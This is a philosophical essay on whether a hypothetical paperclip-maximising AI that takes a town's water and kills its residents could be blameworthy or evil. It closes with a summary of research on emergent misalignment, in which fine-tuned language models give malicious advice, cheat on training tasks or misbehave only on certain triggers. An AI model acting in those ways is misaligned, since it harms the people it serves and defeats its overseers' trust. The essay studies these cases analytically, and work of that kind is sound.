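Sparrow wrote that we typically baulk at the idea that a robot could be morally responsible for a death. Many participants in the experiments did not, at least when given a rating scale, but some did. In the earlier studies by Malle and his colleagues, about 30% of participants dismissed the idea of artificial moral agents altogether, and most of the mock jurors never assigned the AI any fault.

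These findings are useful to lawmakers and to anyone worried that companies will use their machines to avoid responsibility, but they are much weaker evidence that a machine deserves blame. Medieval courts tried pigs for killing children, and few people now conclude from this that the pigs were blameworthy. People's judgements about machines are also influenced by features that seem irrelevant to whether a machine deserves blame, such as whether a drawing makes the robot look human. Tok, Powell and Guellaï (2026), in *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents*, examined 36 studies and found that human-like behaviour and cultural context both influence whether people see a machine as a moral agent.

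Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between how much fault jurors assigned to an AI and how far they thought the AI systems they used in their own lives could plan or feel (correlations of 0.12 and 0.11, neither clearly different from zero). This is some evidence against the idea that people blame machines because they imagine that machines have minds, but jurors may have thought differently about the AI in the story.

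Some readers of Strawson think responsibility depends entirely on our practices. If they are right, popular judgement would count for more. Stuart and Kneer make the related claim that blame is a social phenomenon, and that even a mistaken habit of blaming machines could become morally and legally important if it spread. But people's answers currently vary so much with the story and its wording that it is hard to identify a settled practice.

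The experiments also leave out much of what philosophers disagree about. Stuart and Kneer varied whether the robot knew about the groundwater, but not whether it understood why poisoning people is wrong. If participants had read that the robot could explain this perfectly but did not care, some might have blamed it more, while others might have decided that it could not care and blamed it less.

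## Whether the agent could be called evil or good

Calling the factory AI evil is the gravest of the four judgements about it. The philosopher Marcus Singer thought "evil" was "the worst possible term of opprobrium imaginable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* (2013) distinguishes this narrow use of the word from a broad one that also covers toothaches and harmless lies. The deaths of 10,000 people are an evil in the broad sense whatever caused them, but only a morally responsible agent can do evil in the narrow sense, which rules out hurricanes and rattlesnakes.

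The uncomprehending version, which has no moral concepts, is therefore hard to call evil. The comprehending and conscious versions could be called evil only if they deserve blame. Even if they do, philosophers disagree about what makes a blameworthy killing evil.

### Harm, malice and pleasure

Claudia Card defines evils as reasonably foreseeable, intolerable harms that result from inexcusable wrongs. She counts a harm as intolerable if it makes life not worth living from the victim's point of view, and one of her examples is having no clean drinking water. She leaves motives out of the definition because she wants her theory to help victims more than to explain perpetrators. The factory AI foresees that the residents will die of thirst, and making paperclips does not justify their deaths. On Card's account, taking the water is evil unless the AI has an excuse. Luke Russell reaches the same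 verdict more directly because he thinks an evil act is just a very wrong one.

Many people will resist calling Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser evil because they associate evil with malice, and the maximiser is indifferent to people, not hostile. In a passage that Caplan (2016) quotes, Yudkowsky describes leaving people alive as a loss of potential paperclips. If evil requires wanting to harm others for its own sake, the maximiser isn't evil.

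Todd Calder's definition of evil requires more than causing harm but less than malice. He thinks an evildoer must want the victim to suffer serious harm, or want something that cannot happen without it, for the sake of an unworthy goal. A goal is unworthy if achieving it along with the harm would leave the world worse than if neither happened. The factory AI wants all the water, and during the drought it can have all of it only if the residents go without. It therefore seems to meet Calder's definition, even though it does not want or intend their deaths. Calder also considers someone who routinely runs down pedestrians out of indifference and feels nothing while doing it. That person seems evil and is not very different from the AI.

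Hillel Steiner defines evil acts as wrong acts that give pleasure to whoever does them. By this definition, the two versions without feelings could never do evil. The conscious version could if, like Aaronson's machine, it felt something like an orgasm with each paperclip. This is strange because the machine's pleasure has nothing to do with its victims. Steiner's critics say that a serial killer who tortured people without enjoying it would still be evil.

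Suppose an engineer changes the AI's goal from maximizing paperclips to maximizing hours of human pain. It would probably give the residents just enough water to keep them alive, because dead people feel no pain. It wants harm for its own sake, which is malice on any definition that doesn't also require hatred. Steiner's view implies that the machine does no evil if it has no feelings, which counts against the view.

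To an AI that maximises pain but has never felt anything, pain may be only a pattern of nerve activity to produce, much as a paperclip maximiser produces bent wire. Someone who thinks the paperclip maximiser lacks what it takes to be evil could say the same of this AI. The clearest case of an evil AI is a conscious pain maximiser that knows what agony is like and wants more of it for that reason.

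### Missing concern and evil character

Some philosophers try to explain evil by what evildoers lack. On Eve Garrard's account, a weighty reason can "silence" a lesser one, so that the lesser one stops counting at all. If a child is drowning in a shallow pond, the wish to keep your clothes clean is no longer any reason to stay out of the water. For an evildoer, the wish for clean clothes silences the reason to save the child. The factory AI is likewise completely unmoved by the residents' thirst because of its goal of making paperclips.

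Garrard's critics object that someone who felt a slight urge to save the child, but not enough to get wet, would also do evil. Similarly, in the reservoir case, the AI that valued each life at 50,000 paperclips had some concern for the residents and still kept all the water. On Garrard's account it did no evil, although it did the same thing to the same people as an AI with no concern for them.

Adam Morton thinks evildoers lack barriers against harming others that they ought to have. A human without these barriers lacks something nearly everyone else has. It is less obvious that a machine ought to have them, and Harman would presumably deny it, since he thinks "ought" does not apply to agents without the relevant motives.

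Hannah Arendt thought that Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the Nazi camps, had no monstrous motives. She attributed his crimes to "sheer thoughtlessness", which she distinguished from stupidity. Eichmann could have thought about the morality of what he was doing, whereas the uncomprehending version of the agent, which seems similar in combining great competence with thoughtlessness, has no moral concepts with which to do so. The comprehending version also differs from Eichmann, because it has thought about the morality of its actions and is unmoved.

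In her earlier work, Arendt described "radical evil" as making human beings superfluous as human beings, without any humanly understandable motive such as self-interest. People are superfluous to the factory AI in a fairly literal sense. But Arendt was describing what totalitarian states did deliberately, whereas the AI never aims to degrade anyone.

Other accounts start with the evil person rather than the evil act. Daniel Haybron thinks evil people almost always lack empathy and have no motive to do what is right. Critics find this too strict, because a man who regularly tortures children for fun but is truly compassionate towards the elderly would not count as evil. The factory AI has no such redeeming trait, and fits Haybron's description better than almost any human could.

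Russell calls people evil if they are strongly disposed to do evil when nobody is deceiving, threatening or pressuring them. He adds this condition because of Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which ordinary people followed a researcher's instructions to give strangers what they believed were dangerous electric shocks. Nobody is pressuring the factory AI, and it would take any town's water if that meant more paperclips.

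Some theorists add that an evil character is fixed, so evil people are nearly beyond reform. No moral argument would reform the factory AI, but an engineer with access to its utility function might do so in minutes. Calder doubts that being fixed matters, because someone with a settled disposition to do evil does not seem clearly worse than someone who has the same disposition today but is too fickle to keep it.

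The table applies these accounts on the assumption that each machine is responsible for what it does.

| What evil requires | Comprehending version | Conscious version | Pain maximiser without feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable, intolerable, inexcusable harm (Card) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wanting something inseparable from serious harm, for an unworthy goal (Calder) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wanting harm for its own sake | No | No | Yes |
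| Pleasure in a wrong act (Steiner) | No | If making paperclips pleases it | No |
| Being unmoved by overwhelming moral reasons (Garrard) | Yes | Yes, unless it feels concern for people | Yes |
| A character without concern for the good (Haybron) | Yes | Yes, unless it feels concern for people | Yes |
| A strong disposition to do evil freely (Russell) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most of these accounts of evil require neither malice nor pleasure, so they do not support the common argument that the maximiser cannot be evil because it hates nobody. The bigger obstacle to calling it evil is whether it is responsible for its actions. Anyone who is sure that the comprehending version deserves blame for 10,000 deaths will have trouble explaining why it is not also evil.

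### Whether the maximiser has anything like a morality

In a 2010 online discussion, someone asked what separates a paperclip maximiser from a power maximiser or a pain maximiser, since all three have intentions and values. Another participant answered that "values" has two meanings. Human moral values come with emotions. We judge people who don't share our values, and we can feel guilty when we violate them. A utility function only describes what a machine pursues. As usually described, the maximiser has nothing similar enough to a morality for it to be immoral.

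This participant would have called two other machines evil. The first has ordinary desires but overrides them for its ideal of making paperclips, and it looks down on anyone who doesn't share that ideal, much like a dictator who sincerely believes in genocide. The second has a basic urge to make paperclips, and the mechanism that is supposed to override that urge with kinder values has failed. The participant compared it to a sociopath, who belongs to a kind of being that normally understands morality.

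The opposing view was that whatever talks and generally interacts like a person is a person, and people can be evil. By this test, the comprehending version would be evil if it chatted with the residents while it drained their reservoir, but perhaps not if it worked in silence. It seems wrong for the verdict to depend so heavily on conversation. The first participant's argument also has a gap, because it fits the uncomprehending version much better than the others. The comprehending version can at least say that its own conduct is wrong, and the conscious version might feel frustrated when production falls.

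The defender of the personhood test admitted to having little use for the word "evil", which people mostly use to make others do what they want. Some philosophers would go further and drop the concept. Inga Clendinnen and Philip Cole argue that calling people evil does not explain why they acted as they did. In the case of the factory AI, we can already explain its actions by its goal and its forecast. Cole also thinks the word is dangerous. Calling this AI evil might lead people to refuse to bargain with it, although it would give up some of the water for a shipment of steel. Card replies that people can also abuse "right" and "wrong", and that nobody proposes to give those up.

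### Artificial evil

One way to apply the word "evil" to machines is to stop requiring a responsible agent. Floridi and Sanders, in *Artificial Evil and the Foundation of Computer Ethics* (2001), count any action as evil if it damages its victim severely and unnecessarily. Philosophers have traditionally divided evils into moral ones, for which people are responsible, and natural ones, such as floods. Floridi and Sanders think some cases fit neither group. In one of their examples, a monitor restarts during an operation because its software is not fully compatible with other programs, which puts the patient at greater risk.

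They call the harm that artificial agents cause "artificial evil". They use "agent" to mean roughly anything that affects its surroundings, including traffic and pollution as well as robots and computer viruses. Unlike traffic, a robot is autonomous in the sense that it controls its own states and pursues its own goals without direct intervention.

Floridi and Sanders conclude that there can be evil actions for which nobody is to blame, and that a machine is evil in a derivative sense if it regularly causes them. An obvious objection is that artificial evil is really moral evil, since people made the machines. They accept this for pollution, which depends directly on what people do, but they compare the makers of autonomous machines to parents, who are not normally responsible for their children's sins.

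The comparison with parents is weaker than it looks, because grown children take over responsibility for what they do. Floridi and Sanders themselves compare machines to pets, which can cause harm without being responsible for it. But people often blame the owner of a dog that bites.

The factory AI also probably does not need a category of its own. If its makers were careless, they are responsible for the deaths, and if the AI is a responsible agent, it is responsible. In either case, the deaths are a moral evil. Otherwise, we can judge them as we judge deaths in an earthquake. Calling the deaths artificial adds a fact about their cause, which is useful to engineers because they can redesign the machine.

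Floridi and Sanders note that technology keeps turning natural evils into moral ones. A future death from smallpox would be somebody's fault, because people now know how to prevent it. Artificial evils should likewise become moral ones as engineers learn to test their machines, so fewer evils may count as artificial even as the machines become more powerful.

### Liking paperclips and overriding everyone else

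If the factory AI is evil, the fault could lie in its goal or in what it does to other people. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith imagines a group of kind and scrupulously law-abiding humans who spend their money on paperclips and keep them in their garages, or in warehouses if they are rich. He compares these people to stamp collectors and people who listen to noise music, and a liberal society should not stop them.

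Carlsmith then compares the maximiser with a utilitarian who wants as much pleasure in the universe as possible. As Bostrom also noted, this utilitarian would have reason to take people apart to get it, so a better goal would not have saved the town. Carlsmith thinks both agents lack niceness, which involves giving some weight to what others want simply because they want it. Nice agents also respect boundaries, such as those around other people's bodies and property.

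This seems right about the worst thing the factory AI does, which is to take water that other people need to live. But its goal is not quite as innocent as a hobby. Carlsmith's collectors care about paperclips and also about treating their neighbours properly. The AI's fault is that it cares about nothing except paperclips, so it will respect a boundary only while doing so serves its goal.

Carlsmith also imagines that the collectors gradually and lawfully come to control most of the resources in the universe. He thinks turning nearly all of them into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste, even if everyone else kept a large and secure share. But he insists that this is a different kind of problem from killing people and taking their things, so competing with the collectors for unclaimed galaxies would not be like fighting off an invader.

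His tolerance does not extend to sadists who want to use their backyards as torture chambers. The pain maximiser's goal is itself at fault, because the agent cannot achieve it without violating someone. Several theorists think that even a sadist who never harmed anyone might have an evil character, but nobody would say this of a harmless paperclip collector.

### An AI whose goal happens to be human welfare

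Haybron and some other theorists hold that an evil person is the mirror image of a moral saint. Russell disagrees, because evil people can be brave or loyal, while a saint must be admirable in every respect. If the engineers had instead given the same planner the single final goal that people live long and happy lives, it would have sent all the water to the town. Would this welfare AI, the maximiser's mirror image, deserve any praise?

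Immanuel Kant held that an action has moral worth only if the agent does it because it is right. His example is a shopkeeper who charges inexperienced customers a fair price because a good reputation is good for business. The shopkeeper acts rightly but deserves no moral credit, since he would presumably cheat them if it paid. Kant also thought putting self-interest above morality is the worst form of human evil. Most philosophers now reject this, because it treats an honest trader with selfish motives as no better than a torturer.

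Kant's shopkeeper resembles a paperclip maximiser that spares the town in return for steel. The welfare AI is more like Kant's naturally sympathetic man, who helps others because he enjoys making them happy. Kant thought this man deserved encouragement, but that his help had no moral worth either.

Later accounts are more favorable to him. Nomy Arpaly discusses Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. She thinks Huck deserves praise because he responds to Jim's humanity, which is what makes helping Jim right. Julia Markovits similarly holds that an action has moral worth if the agent's reasons for doing it are the reasons that make it right. The welfare AI sends the water because people need it to live, and this is also why sending the water is right. On these accounts, it may deserve some credit even if it doesn't know what "right"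 means.

Two doubts remain about calling the welfare AI good. First, it maximizes total welfare, and the right act does not always do that. It would drain one town to save two slightly larger ones, and might break any promise for a small gain in happiness. So its reasons are good, but they only partly match a decent person's. Second, anyone who denies, as Véliz does, that unfeeling machines can act for moral reasons will say that the welfare AI merely calculates and values nothing.

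The welfare AI and the maximiser differ only in their utility functions. Whether someone who refuses to praise the first must also refuse to blame the second depends on why they withhold praise. Someone who thinks the welfare AI deserves no credit because an engineer chose its goal, or because it is not a moral agent, has an equally good reason not to blame the maximiser. But a Kantian who withholds praise because the welfare AI lacks the right motive need not excuse the maximiser. Similarly, a shopkeeper who deserves no praise for being honest for profit would still deserve blame for cheating for profit.

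One could also praise the welfare AI without blaming the maximiser. Susan Wolf argued in 1980 that people can deserve praise for a good act done for good reasons even if they could not have done otherwise, but do not deserve blame for a bad act they could not have avoided. She later imagined JoJo, whose father, a brutal dictator, raises him to see nothing wrong with torture. She thinks JoJo is not responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to judge that torture is wrong. This excuse fits the uncomprehending version. The comprehending version can make the judgement, at least in words, so to excuse it Wolf would have to say that it cannot act on what it knows.

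### Models that learned about evil from human writing

The imagined maximiser would use the concept of evil only to predict people. Language models, by contrast, learn from huge amounts of human writing, much of it about wicked characters, and this seems to affect how they misbehave. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, experts surveyed beforehand failed to predict the result.

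Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found a similar effect when they trained models on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When they asked a model trained on wrong car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. To find the cause, they looked for patterns in the model's internal activity that had become stronger after such training. They then strengthened or weakened each pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

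The pattern that most controlled the misbehaviour responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced answers in the style of "a comically evil character", while weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that training it to give bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, along with their other vices.

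Anthropic's work on "persona vectors", which VentureBeat covered in 2025, treats character traits in a similar way. Researchers prompt a model to display a trait and then to avoid it, and subtract the average internal activity in the second case from that in the first:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no trait}}$$

Adding $v$ to the model's activity strengthens the trait, and subtracting $v$ weakens it. Researchers first have to describe the trait in words. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), the description of an evil persona includes acting "out of malice and hatred" and enjoying human pain. This is close to what Thomas and Steiner mean by evil. By that description, the factory AI is not evil, and a model could score highly on it without harming anyone.

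The meaning a model has learned to attach to an act also seems to matter. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes work at Anthropic on models that learned to cheat on their training tasks and then misbehaved more widely. When researchers used extra documents to break the association between this kind of cheating and bad behaviour, the wider misbehaviour disappeared. A maximiser has no such associations, so stealing one reservoir would not make it more inclined to lie or take revenge, except where doing so would produce more paperclips.

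Other researchers doubt that these models have acquired a generally evil character. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that misaligned models give less evil answers the further a question is from their training material. Across four models, the average correlation between distance and evilness was −0.745, compared with −0.082 when the researchers told ordinary models to be evil. But the models told to be evil varied widely, and one of them, Olmo, had a correlation of −0.663, about the same as after the misalignment training. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that such training also damages a model's ability to keep its characters distinct and coherent, which would make the result closer to an incoherent character than an evil one.

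People's stories about villains may give a model a villainous character without being enough to bring it out. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) made well-behaved models misbehave in up to 62% of cases by strengthening single patterns linked to such personas. Further training on human-written documents did not reliably produce the effect, but training on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did.

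These models resemble the second machine from the 2010 discussion, whose kinder values were supposed to override a worse urge but failed to. They also have something in common with the comprehending version. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that misaligned versions of GPT-4.1 rated themselves as more harmful than the original model did. But rating itself as harmful does not make a model malicious, just as playing Iago well does not make an actor malicious.

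The comparison with an actor holds only if there is someone behind the role. Anthropic describes the helpful assistant that a model plays, before the later stages of training, as pure roleplay. But in a 2026 interview summarised by Qureshi, the AI researcher Owain Evans guesses that most of what looks like sophisticated agency in these models works through such characters, with no alien agent behind them. If Evans is right, a model's malicious character may be the only agent to judge.

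The agent's character would be unusually changeable. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples, although Evans found that such repairs often fail when a question resembles the original training. One model trained on a mixture of harmful and ordinary seafood recipes behaved well in general and became misaligned only in response to certain prompts. On Haybron's account, that model would not be evil, because it behaves well most of the time. His critics, who think that a man can be kind to the elderly and still be evil, would have to decide how often a model must behave badly to count as evil.
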